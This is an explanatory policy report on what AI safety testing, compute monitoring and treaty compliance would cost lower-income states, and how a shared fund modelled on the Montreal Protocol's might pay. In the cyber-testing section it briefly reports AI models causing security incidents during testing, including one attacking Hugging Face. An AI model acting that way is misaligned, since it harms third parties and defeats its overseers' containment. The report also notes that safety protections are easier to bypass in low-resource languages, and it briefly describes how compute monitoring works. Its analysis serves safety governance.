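# Paying for AI safety evaluation and treaty compliance in lower-income countries

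## What AI agreements would ask of lower-income states

Governments and researchers have drafted a growing number of international rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Under the stricter drafts, a participating state might have to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, keep track of large computing facilities on its territory, report to an international body and penalise firms that break the rules. Some rich countries already have agencies for parts of this work. Most lower-income states (those the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income) have no such agencies, and many could not pay for them alone.

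Other states, companies or foundations could cover some of the costs through a shared fund, which would spend their contributions under common rules in countries that qualify. No AI agreement adopted by December 2026 appears to have such a fund. The best-known precedent is the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The fund pays developing countries' agreed costs of complying with the treaty. How far this precedent applies to AI depends first on what duties an AI agreement would impose and on which states.

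### Evaluation, compute monitoring and compliance

A safety evaluation tests an AI system, before or after release, for dangerous capabilities, failures and weak safeguards. Evaluators give the system questions and tasks and record what it manages to do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself) among the capabilities evaluators may look for.

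AI safety evaluation is still immature. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift a score considerably, and nobody can foresee every scenario in which a system might do harm. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's testing institute, which says that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. They also relay the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of some dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is a long way from helping a novice build a weapon. A treaty could therefore oblige a state to run tests and act on the results, but could not sensibly oblige it to guarantee that a system is safe. The treaty would also have to allow the list of tests to be updated.

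An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, often before release, and tries to improve the tests. Much of this work depends on the goodwill of developers. In May 2026, the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements on pre-release testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). It had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. A lower-income state that founded an institute would start without such agreements, and money for salaries would not secure them.

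"Compute" is short for computing power. Compute monitoring means tracking advanced AI chips, the data centres that house them and the large computations developers run on them. The largest of these computations are training runs, in which a developer builds a model by adjusting it over vast amounts of data. Their size is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Compute appeals to treaty designers because it is physical and few companies make the chips.

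*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how monitoring might develop. Developers would tell their government before a large run, and data-centre operators would report their large sites and the big jobs that foreign customers run there. Auditors would then receive anonymised reports on how operators use their chips. One technique is to send a cryptographic challenge to random chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is running. Later, inspectors could visit sites to check the reports.

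Compliance covers everything a state must do to meet its duties under an agreement, including passing a law, staffing an authority, filing reports and investigating breaches. The compliance cost is what the state, or firms in it, must spend to do this.

### Three kinds of lower-income state

A state's duties would depend on the AI activity on its territory. Some states only use models that foreign companies built, others host large data centres, and a few have their own developers. The table shows what a strict agreement would plausibly require of each group.

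| Kind of state | Safety evaluation | Compute monitoring | Reporting and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses imported models only | Read and judge foreign test results; test in local languages and settings | Record imports of advanced chips, if there are any | Report incidents; set rules for public purchasing; name a responsible authority |
| Hosts large data centres | Same as for a user state | Register sites; collect usage reports; admit inspectors; check for missing chips | Act against an operator that hides a training run |
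| Has its own developers | Carry out or order tests before and after release | Same as for a host, plus advance notice of large training runs | Pause or penalise a developer |

Most lower-income states probably belong in the first row. Advanced chips and AI capabilities are mainly in the United States and China, and Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes many other countries as dependent on technology they neither develop nor fully control. Their duties look light but still require trained people. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, reported from a UN meeting in July 2026 that developing countries need help with evaluations, purchasing standards and incident reporting. One speaker there, Urvashi Aneja of the Indian research studio Digital Futures Lab, called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed AI divides. Foreign institutes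 have little reason of their own to do some of this work, such as testing in local languages.

States that host data centres face a more awkward task, because the operator and its customers may both be foreign. The state would then have to collect records of computations that it has little means of judging. Most lower-income states may remain unable to host the largest sites. Belfield estimates that a data centre for the biggest training run possible by 2030 would draw about 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear plants supply. Smaller sites would still matter to an agreement that covered cloud computing or chip smuggling.

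Whether a state counts as a developer state depends heavily on the agreement's threshold. Most proposals cover only models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Among those that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the threshold ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. By Belfield's figures, training OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵. The lowest threshold would cover a model trained with half the compute of GPT-2, an amount that a modest national language project could exceed. The highest would cover only models on about the scale of GPT-4 or above, and few lower-income states could have a developer of that size. India is the most likely to have one. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, single it out, apart from China, as a country outside the West with significant AI capabilities. In several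 proposals, the threshold is also expected to change as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train the same model, which could bring in more states later.

### Duties in existing and proposed texts

The only broad AI treaty so far is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, adopted in 2024. States outside Europe can join. Any state that ratifies it must assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, provide for oversight, and report to a conference of the parties. These duties are general, and each state has wide freedom in how it meets them. The convention does not require states to count chips, and it has no fund for parties that cannot afford to comply.

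The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in the same year as part of the Pact for the Future, is a non-binding political declaration. In it, governments committed to setting up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, and to helping developing countries build capacity. The Compact included no funding of its own. The UN Secretary-General followed it with a report on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity and proposed a voluntary Global Fund for AI. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists the report among the UN's recent steps.

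According to Tanner and colleagues, 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and expects to host in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which does not suggest that members would face heavy testing duties.

Researchers' proposals go much further. Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a binding, conditional AI safety treaty. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to pass audits of their models, information security and internal governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes would have the authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The researchers' summary of the treaty's main elements does not include a compliance fund. The treaty also relies on institutes that hardly any lower-income state has. A state without one would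 have to build one, share one with its neighbours or accept the judgement of another country's institute, which could mean a foreign body halting a domestic project.

Belfield instead proposes certifying states. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check whether each state's rules for the most advanced AI meet a common standard. A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would bar states without a certified regime from importing state-of-the-art chips. These duties would also be binding. In return, states that comply would receive hardware and a share in the benefits of AI, but the core bargain does not include cash.

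Belfield argues that the burden would be small, since only five to ten very large companies matter and compliance would cost them a fraction of what they spend on development. This argument is reasonable for companies but applies less well to states. A government that wants advanced chips for its universities might need a certified regime even if it has no developer to regulate, and an agency has fixed costs whether it oversees ten firms or none. A fair version of the scheme would probably need a lighter certificate for states that only use AI.

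Binding duties of this kind do not seem imminent. The United States, which has the largest share of advanced computing, issued an executive order in June 2026 under which developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or clearance.

### How few lower-income states have the institutions

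In early 2025, Scholefield and colleagues listed safety institutes or similar bodies in the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, none of which is a lower-income state. The list was incomplete, because Kenya had joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as a founding member in November 2024, and India announced an institute in January 2025. Others may have followed, but these are only two of the roughly 75 countries in the World Bank's two lower income groups.

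AI regulators are scarce, at least in Africa, where the evidence is most specific. Okolo and Raji found that by July 2025 about 13 of the African Union's 55 members had an AI strategy or a draft policy, which is still far from having a regulator, and not all of the 13 were lower-income. Nigeria and Kenya had gone further and had bills before their legislatures. But the Nigerian bill that Okolo and Raji examined does not sort AI systems by level of risk and lacks technical specifications, and critics say the Kenyan bill has no effective means of enforcement.

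The UN's scientific panel put the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries, including rich ones. In low-income countries, only 27% of people used the internet in 2024, according to International Telecommunication Union figures cited by Okolo and Raji. This scarcity weakens a state's ability to test AI systems, but a country without a large data centre also has very little to monitor, so monitoring would cost it close to nothing until somebody builds one.

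### The UN process in December 2026

Lower-income states have had little say in most AI rule-making. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, criticized earlier initiatives for leaving out whole parts of the world. According to AEI's *Towards consensus on AI science and governance*, only seven countries, all of them developed, belonged to every major initiative. The General Assembly responded in August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325 by consensus. The resolution created two bodies.

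The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all the UN's regions and is co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. It attributed the divide between countries to differences in their capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as in access. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they feared politicising the evidence. The panel can therefore inform a decision about duties, but someone else has to make it.

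The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, might fill that role. It is open to all UN members and first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The organisers had gathered more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The two aims need not compete, because a state cannot carry out safety duties without capacity, but the ranking suggests what many governments would want in exchange for accepting such duties.

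In the session on safety, Costa Rica suggested shared incident reporting, evaluation in several languages and mutual recognition of test results, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Mutual recognition would help poorer states most, since they would not have to repeat tests that another country has already done. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for financing to back AI commitments in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reviewed the national statements and found very little about where states might deal with AI as a danger to peace or security. It saw access to AI, together with the capability to govern it, as the theme that could yield real commitments.

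The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw four areas of emerging agreement, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that governments weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them takes sustained investment and cooperation.
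- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and the protection of children above all, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a suitable place to work on it together.

None of the four points requires anyone to evaluate models, monitor compute or report incidents. The second calls for investment but doesn't specify who would pay or how much. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) highlights the co-chairs' concession that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". In January, the New York University center's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed something much more concrete, a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models.

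The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because they must hold talks among governments to reach "common understandings" on priority areas, which will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. Tanner and colleagues expected that review to coincide with the Dialogue, but the Center on International Cooperation, writing in November 2026, dates it to September 2027. The General Assembly has not yet provided for a third Dialogue.

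## What evaluation, compute monitoring and compliance cost

There appears to be no full estimate of what an AI agreement would cost a lower-income state, so anyone who wants a total has to add up the separate costs. Some governments publish the budgets of their safety institutes, and researchers have recorded what they paid to run tests. The available figures for audit fees and the budget of an international AI body are rough estimates. Chip registers, inspections and tests in local languages seem to have no published price.

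Salaries, an office and a legal department are fixed costs, about the same whether a state tests two models or twenty. Testing costs rise with the number of models, and inspection costs rise with the number of data centres. Most lower-income states have few developers and few large data centres, so fixed costs would probably make up most of their bill.

### Staff and the budgets of safety institutes

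The UK's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, or about $89 million, and more than 100 technical staff. That comes to at most £660,000 for each technical employee, which also covers policy staff, research and other costs. At that rate, $5 million a year would support roughly five or six technical staff. The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, which the £66 million probably doesn't include.

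British spending is rising. HM Treasury, in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), announced a further £120 million for the institute in October but did not say how many years it would cover. Hürriyet Daily News, in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, converts the sum to $161 million.

The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill before Congress would give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it because he could not yet say exactly what the centre would require. Both institutes test the world's most advanced models,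 but the other has almost nine times the American institute's budget. These budgets reflect what governments chose to spend, so they are weak evidence of what adequate testing costs.

The figures for lower-income states are even less informative. India runs its safety institute as a "virtual" body under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. In February 2026, Raman Jit Singh Chima of the digital-rights group Access Now told ThePrint that it was unclear how much the government had spent on the institute. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that the government budgeted 20 billion rupees for the whole mission in 2025–26, cut the estimate to 8 billion during the year, and budgeted 10 billion (a little over $100 million) for 2026–27. Over 85% of the mission's computing subsidy has gone to developing Indian generative models. None of these sums is a budget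 for safety testing, and Kenya does not appear to have published a comparable figure either.

Lower wages would reduce the bill, though perhaps by less than a finance ministry would hope. A unit in Nairobi or Dhaka could hire lawyers and administrators at local rates, but people who can test advanced AI systems have offers from private companies, often abroad. At the hearing FedScoop covered, Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science and technology official, told Congress that even the American government struggles to recruit such experts because they could easily earn more elsewhere. He wants to bring them in for limited "tours of duty". A lower-income state could try the same, but it would be competing with richer governments.

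### What it costs to run a test

The best public cost records are for benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks used to compare models. Older benchmarks mostly score a model's answers to questions. Newer ones test agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser. Agents use much more computing per task, so the tests are more expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects the prices of many such tests. The table gives a selection.

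| Benchmark | What the AI system has to do | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | Answer questions in 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 for models reached over the internet |
| GAIA | Solve general assistant tasks in several steps | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Complete seven AI research engineering tasks | $140 to $840, computing only |
| MLE-Bench | Compete in 75 machine-learning contests | About $5,500 |
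| PaperBench | Reproduce 20 research papers from scratch | About $9,500 |

Some of these prices are recorded fees, while others are estimates based on recorded computing hours and an assumed hourly rate, such as $2.50 for an H100 chip. The ranges are wide because the price depends on the model and the software around it. Paying more does not reliably produce a better result. On GAIA, one agent answered 28.5% of the questions correctly for $2,828, while another answered 57.6% correctly for $1,686.

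Testers also have to repeat each test, because a single run doesn't show how reliably a system performs. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent succeeded on 60% of tasks in a single attempt but on only 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that compares agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks once. Hugging Face calculates that eight runs of each would cost about $320,000, or roughly $36,000 per model. Eight runs of PaperBench would add about $76,000. A thorough set of benchmark tests for one model might therefore cost about $100,000, excluding salaries.

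Researchers can cut older question-and-answer benchmarks to a hundredth of their size or less and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the best available method reduces the work by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. These shortcuts also work better for ranking models than for testing their safety, because safety testers are often looking for rare failures that a smaller sample could miss.

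Most of these benchmarks measure general ability, and tests of dangerous abilities could cost more. Testing a model's hacking skill requires computers that the model cannot escape from. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, Hürriyet Daily News reports. In the best-known case, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face. A new national unit would have to pay for secure facilities before its first serious cyber test, and there seems to be no public figure for that cost.

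Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen fast, while the price of running the newest models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year because the models are larger and do more reasoning before they answer. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that the price of a given score falls 9- to 900-fold a year and that a thorough evaluation programme costs millions of dollars a year.

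A state that waited a year could thus repeat today's tests for a fraction of the price. But by then many more people could afford the same capability, including those who would misuse it. Cottier worries that without expensive early tests, governments will have little time to prepare. It would be sensible for a well-funded body to run the early tests and publish the results, and for poorer states to run cheaper checks of their own later.

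### Access to models and human experts

Anyone can pay to use a released model. Companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and their rates vary widely. In Hugging Face's comparison, a million input tokens cost $15 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, both models from 2025.

Access to models before release has no market price, because developers still choose whether to grant it. A bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* would require them to grant it, but only to American agencies. The National Security Agency would get 30 days to examine a model, and could get another 30. The bill's sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. If the outside testers American companies use have trouble getting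 clearance, a foreign government's new testing unit probably will too.

Most lower-income states would therefore test models after release and see less of how they work. The UN's scientific panel found in its July 2026 report that developing countries often depend on AI they cannot build, inspect or audit, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). Testing after release is cheaper because it needs no special agreement or secure link to a developer, but it can only find dangers the public is already exposed to.

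Some tests also need human experts to set a baseline. The baseline for RE-Bench comes from 71 attempts by experts, each lasting up to eight hours, for a total of up to 568 hours of skilled work. That labour costs far more than the few hundred dollars of computing for an AI's attempt. Later testers can reuse the human results, so only one organisation has to pay for them.

Other human tests would be much more expensive. Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, imagines a randomised trial to find out whether AI could help people without expertise create a biological weapon. It would need participants, a control group, laboratory space and tight security, and hardly any lower-income state could run one alone. It would also be pointless for twenty states to each run one, since the answer would be much the same.

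### Why a test in English may not be enough

A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. The UN's scientific panel addressed this problem in a brief of 20 November 2026. According to UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages and found that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some low-resource languages. A low-resource language has little digitised text for a model to learn from, however many people speak it. About 1.2 billion people rely on such languages, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing global digital cooperation and AI innovation across the UN system*.

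*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Schlaepfer, 2026) reviews research that suggests why results from evaluations in English apply poorly in other languages and countries. Developers build and tune their most advanced models for a few languages with plenty of data. The models generally reason better in English than in other languages, and translating a user's question into English does not fully close the gap. A model that works through English internally may also give answers that reflect the habits of English-speaking countries. Some researchers have found differences on certain tasks between native and non-native speakers of English, so a country where English is an official language cannot assume that foreign results apply.

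The UN Development Programme's *Building Safer AI for All Languages* similarly reports that AI systems working in many languages, including Lingala, Quechua and Nepali, respond less to safeguards and are harder to evaluate with standard benchmarks.

A state would not have to repeat every test. Someone who wants a model's help with malware can usually ask in English, so a dangerous ability that testers find in English is a danger everywhere. But language does affect whether safeguards hold and whether ordinary users get correct answers. A state could reasonably accept foreign results on cyber and weapons capabilities and spend its own money testing refusals and uses that matter locally, such as medical or farming advice. Some of this work would also protect people elsewhere, because an attacker in London could use a translation tool to exploit a weak safeguard in Lingala.

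One of the two main costs of local testing is labour, because native speakers have to write the questions and judge the answers. The UN panel recommends developing test sets with native speakers. Translating an English test would carry over assumptions that may not fit locally.

The other cost is computing. Models split text in many low-resource languages into more tokens than the equivalent English, and users pay by the token. Researchers call this the "token tax", according to Schlaepfer. UNDP says using models in such languages can cost up to five times as much as in English. At that rate, the most expensive GAIA run in the table would cost about $14,000 instead of $2,829. Labour would probably still cost more, but nobody appears to have published the price of building a safety test set for a low-resource language.

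States that share a language could divide the work. Kenya and Tanzania, for example, could both use a Swahili test set. Only the parts about local law or services would need to differ.

### Registers, inspections and reporting

A data-centre register lists who owns each large site, how many advanced chips it holds and who rents them. In a country with three such sites, a few officials could probably maintain one. A chip register has to track each chip through import, resale and disposal. This requires customs officers who can recognise the hardware and a database that traders cannot easily falsify.

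Inspections need scarcer skills. Inspectors must count chips and check them against usage records without exposing the business secrets of a foreign operator, who may well object to their presence. Belfield's proposed remote checks would reduce the number of visits, but somebody would still have to develop the software, run it and investigate chips that failed to respond. The evidence does not include the cost of this part of an AI agreement.

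The budgets of existing agencies are only distant comparisons. In its *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive American technology. Congress had not enacted the proposal, and the bureau monitors many technologies besides AI chips worldwide. The UK's October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit that will investigate AI agents that go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). A lower-income state would need much less than either sum, even if it hosted a few sites.

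Reporting looks cheap by comparison because it mostly takes officials' and lawyers' time, but the workload depends on how a treaty is written. One proposal in Scholefield and colleagues' review would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the compute threshold. Other researchers would revise it as often as every couple of months. Each revision could bring new developers under the rules, and officials would have to update their forms, guidance and perhaps the law. A ministry with two people working on AI would struggle to keep up. Revising the threshold less often, or letting user states file a simplified report, would cost nothing and could save a good deal of work.

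### Audits that firms pay for

Companies would pay some compliance costs directly. The only public figure for an audit fee appears to be a rough estimate. In *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, Curl (2024) cites the US Chamber of Commerce, which expects an AI audit to cost a company hundreds of thousands of dollars. To show that fees could help fund an international body, he multiplies about $200,000 by the roughly 45 companies able to build their own foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) and gets about $10 million a year. For comparison, he notes that listed companies spend an average of $2.2 million on complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US financial reporting law.

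The estimate is probably low for a strict treaty, because a company could need three separate audits under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, and because Curl wrote before agent tests became so expensive. Better figures may follow if the United States passes the FRONTIER Act, a pending bill under which independent verification organisations would review the largest developers. Saxena (2026) describes the requirement in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* but does not give a fee.

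Curl considers several hundred thousand dollars affordable for the companies he has in mind, and it surely is, but it would be a heavy expense for a university laboratory in Accra or a start-up in Dhaka. Under the lowest proposed compute threshold, auditing a modest language model could cost more than training it.

### How the estimates have aged since 2024

Curl's article, published by Lawfare in October 2024, was an early attempt to price an international AI organisation. He looked at the budgets of 20 existing organisations, grouped them by function and derived a range for an AI body with the same function:

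- $5 million to $50 million a year for building scientific consensus
- $50 million to $500 million for political coordination, and the same for enforcing standards
- $100 million to $1 billion for managing systemic risks and responding to crises
- $1 billion to $10 billion for joint research, and the same for sharing the benefits of AI

Curl called the existing budgets imperfect proxies, and a tenfold range is too wide for a treaty negotiator to use. His figures also cover only the international body and leave out what each member would spend on its own testers, registers and reports, which is the more pressing question for a lower-income state.

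Since Curl's estimate, the UN's scientific panel has taken on much of the work Curl envisaged for a body modelled on the UN's climate panel, so a new agreement may not have to pay for that work again. The UK has committed more money, while the American institute still has the $10 million Curl reported. Testing has shifted from questions and answers to agents, and a single run can cost thousands of dollars. The security incidents of 2026 suggest that testing budgets also need to cover isolation and incident response. On balance, the cost of enforcing standards on the most advanced models has probably risen within Curl's range, although no one seems to have recalculated it.

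Curl also warned in his article that political feasibility was a bigger obstacle than funding to enforcing standards, because powerful countries would be reluctant to defer to an international body. A fund could pay for inspectors in twenty lower-income states and still have no influence over the countries that have most of the chips.

### Twenty national units or one shared unit

To estimate how much states could save by testing together, suppose that twenty lower-income states each want the same ten models tested every year. Each state could run its own unit, or they could share a larger one, in which case each state pays only for some testing in local languages and settings.

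| Yearly cost | Twenty national units | One shared unit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and running costs | 20 × $5M = $100M | $10M |
| Tests of ten models at $0.1M each | 20 × $1M = $20M | $1M |
| Local testing | None budgeted separately | 20 × $0.5M = $10M |
| **Total** | **$120M** | **$21M** |

The figures are illustrative. A $5 million unit would have half the budget of the American institute, and $0.1 million per model is close to the price of the repeated benchmark tests described above. The $0.5 million for local testing is a guess, because no published figure exists. In a country with many languages, it would pay for little testing in each. Split evenly among the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, it would provide about $23,000 per language.

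Sharing saves $99 million, or more than four-fifths of the cost. The states save $90 million on staff by not running twenty separate units and $19 million by not repeating the tests, and they spend $10 million of that on local testing. The local testing figure is a guess, but sharing would remain cheaper unless local testing cost almost $5.5 million per state. On the same assumptions, sharing costs the same as running separate units for two states and less for three or more.

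Rising test prices would widen the cost gap between separate units and the shared arrangement. The lowest rate of increase that Gundlach and colleagues found in the price of running the newest models was a tripling each year. If the price of testing each model rose at that rate, it would reach $0.9 million after two years. Twenty separate units would then cost $280 million in total, and the shared arrangement would cost $29 million.

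Some of the duplication is avoidable even without a shared unit. Hugging Face complains that companies, academics, auditors and journalists all pay to run the same tests because most of them publish only a final score. If they published their full records in a common format, the next tester could build on those and spend its money on new tests. The UK institute already gives away much of its testing software. A state that used free software and other testers' records could probably run its own national unit for less than the $5 million in the example.

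The cheaper arrangement has drawbacks that the table does not show. One is that a state that receives finished reports from elsewhere may have nobody with the expertise to judge them, question a company about them or decide what they mean for a hospital that wants to buy the system. Even a user state would have these duties. People gain much of this expertise by running tests themselves, and a shared unit in one capital would give that experience to perhaps a few dozen people.

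A state also gives up some control. Twenty governments would have to agree on which ten models to test and which dangers to look for first. One might worry about election propaganda and another about mobile payment fraud, and a small member could wait a long time before the unit got to its concern. If the unit found a serious problem, its members might disagree about whether to publish the finding.

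An outside tester can quickly become less useful to others, and lost trust may be the hardest damage to repair. In November 2026 the American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about its independence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A government that had relied on the centre's published work would have had to find another source. The same could happen to a shared unit if its host country or largest funder gained too much influence. This risk would be lower if the unit had several funders, a board drawn from its members and a duty to publish.

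Separate units also catch each other's mistakes. Hugging Face reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in one version of an airline-booking benchmark. If one shared unit used such a flawed test, all twenty states would receive the same wrong answer. Having a second team repeat a sample of the tests would be a cheap safeguard.

A mixed arrangement would keep much of the saving. If each of the twenty states had a small national team costing $1 million, alongside the shared unit and the local tests, the total would be $41 million, about a third of the cost of separate units. The national teams could choose priorities, run the local tests and explain the results to ministers. Their staff could also spend time at the shared unit, which would spread the experience more widely.

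Such a network could build on an international one for AI capacity-building. Fourteen countries have nominated institutions for it, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. About half are lower-income states, including Ethiopia, Kenya, Rwanda and Senegal. The existing network is meant for training and cooperation, so its members would still have to agree to test models together and find the money to do it.

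## Which costs a shared fund would pay

A shared fund could not pay every bill that a lower-income state connects with AI. Much of the spending would serve the state's own purposes, and contributors would want to know what the agreement had added. Funds attached to environmental treaties therefore tend to pay only the incremental cost, the extra cost a country bears because of the agreement:

Incremental cost = cost with the agreement − cost without it − savings the agreement brings

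Negotiators use "baseline" to mean what a country would spend without the agreement. Suppose a ministry already plans to spend $3 million on a customs database. An AI agreement requires it to add a chip register, which costs $400,000 but saves $100,000 in clerical work. The incremental cost is $300,000, and the ministry still has to pay for the original $3 million database.

Full-cost funding would pay for the database as well as the register, so other countries would be buying a customs system that the ministry wanted anyway. Funding for capacity-building is broader still, and might pay for university courses, faster internet or access to computing, whether or not the agreement requires them. A fund limited to incremental costs would therefore leave out much of the capacity-building that governments asked for in the UN's AI dialogue.

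Incremental and full cost differ little for a state with almost no AI activity. A government that would never have filed an AI incident report has a baseline of zero for that duty, so the incremental cost is the full cost. The distinction matters most where a state is already spending money or would soon have started.

### Who can claim from the Multilateral Fund, and for what

The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund has applied the incremental-cost rule since 1991. *The Multilateral Fund* (Reed, 2011), a presentation from the Fund's secretariat, defined incremental costs as the difference between the status quo and the global community's environmental objective. The status quo is a reasonable baseline for ozone, because a factory that uses a harmful chemical will probably go on using it until somebody pays for new equipment. It would be a worse baseline for AI, because a country with no large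 data centre today may have three in five years, whatever a treaty requires.

*Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), by the treaty's expert body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), describes the Fund's rules. Developing countries qualify if their yearly consumption and production of CFCs and halons, two of the earliest controlled groups of chemicals, fell below 0.3 kilograms per person by a cut-off date in 1999. The 144 countries that qualify, called "Article 5 parties", include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as well as Pakistan, because the test ignores income. An AI fund that applied a similar test to computing power per person would admit rich countries with few data centres, so an income test would suit it better.

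The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* sets out what qualifying countries can claim for. The Secretariat is the treaty's UN office. Eligible costs include:

- converting a factory to a substitute chemical, or building a replacement of equal capacity
- patents, designs and royalties
- retraining staff and adapting technology to local conditions
- retiring equipment early, or leaving it idle
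- importing substitutes and collecting, recycling or destroying old chemicals

Under the list's conditions, a project should use the most cost-effective option, taking the country's industrial strategy into account. The Fund's Executive Committee must check that nobody counts a cost twice, and it considers savings case by case. The Fund pays higher running costs only for a transition period. The Committee can also accept costs not on the list.

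Governments adopted a first version of the list in 1990, which appears in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/18* records that India and Malaysia later proposed amending the list and that the parties sent the proposal to a working group. An AI fund would probably face similar arguments, since each item on such a list determines which countries can claim.

### From a country plan to a payment

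The Fund mostly agrees on a price in advance. A government, usually with help from UNDP, UNEP, UNIDO or the World Bank, prepares a plan to reduce its use of a controlled chemical. The plan uses an agreed starting point, which is the amount of remaining use for which the country can still receive money. The treaty's timetable sets how much of that amount must be cut and by when. The Committee's guidelines set a maximum price per kilogram for each industry.

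Suppose a country's foam factories use 100 tonnes of a chemical. At an example guideline price of $10 per kilogram, the plan can cost at most $1 million. The Fund doesn't pay for the foreign-owned share of a company, which TEAP assumes averages 15% in manufacturing, so the grant would fall to $850,000. The agency that helps the government also receives support costs, which TEAP estimates average 9.6% of the grant, or $81,600 here. The total is $931,600, and it would be lower if the new equipment saved the factories money.

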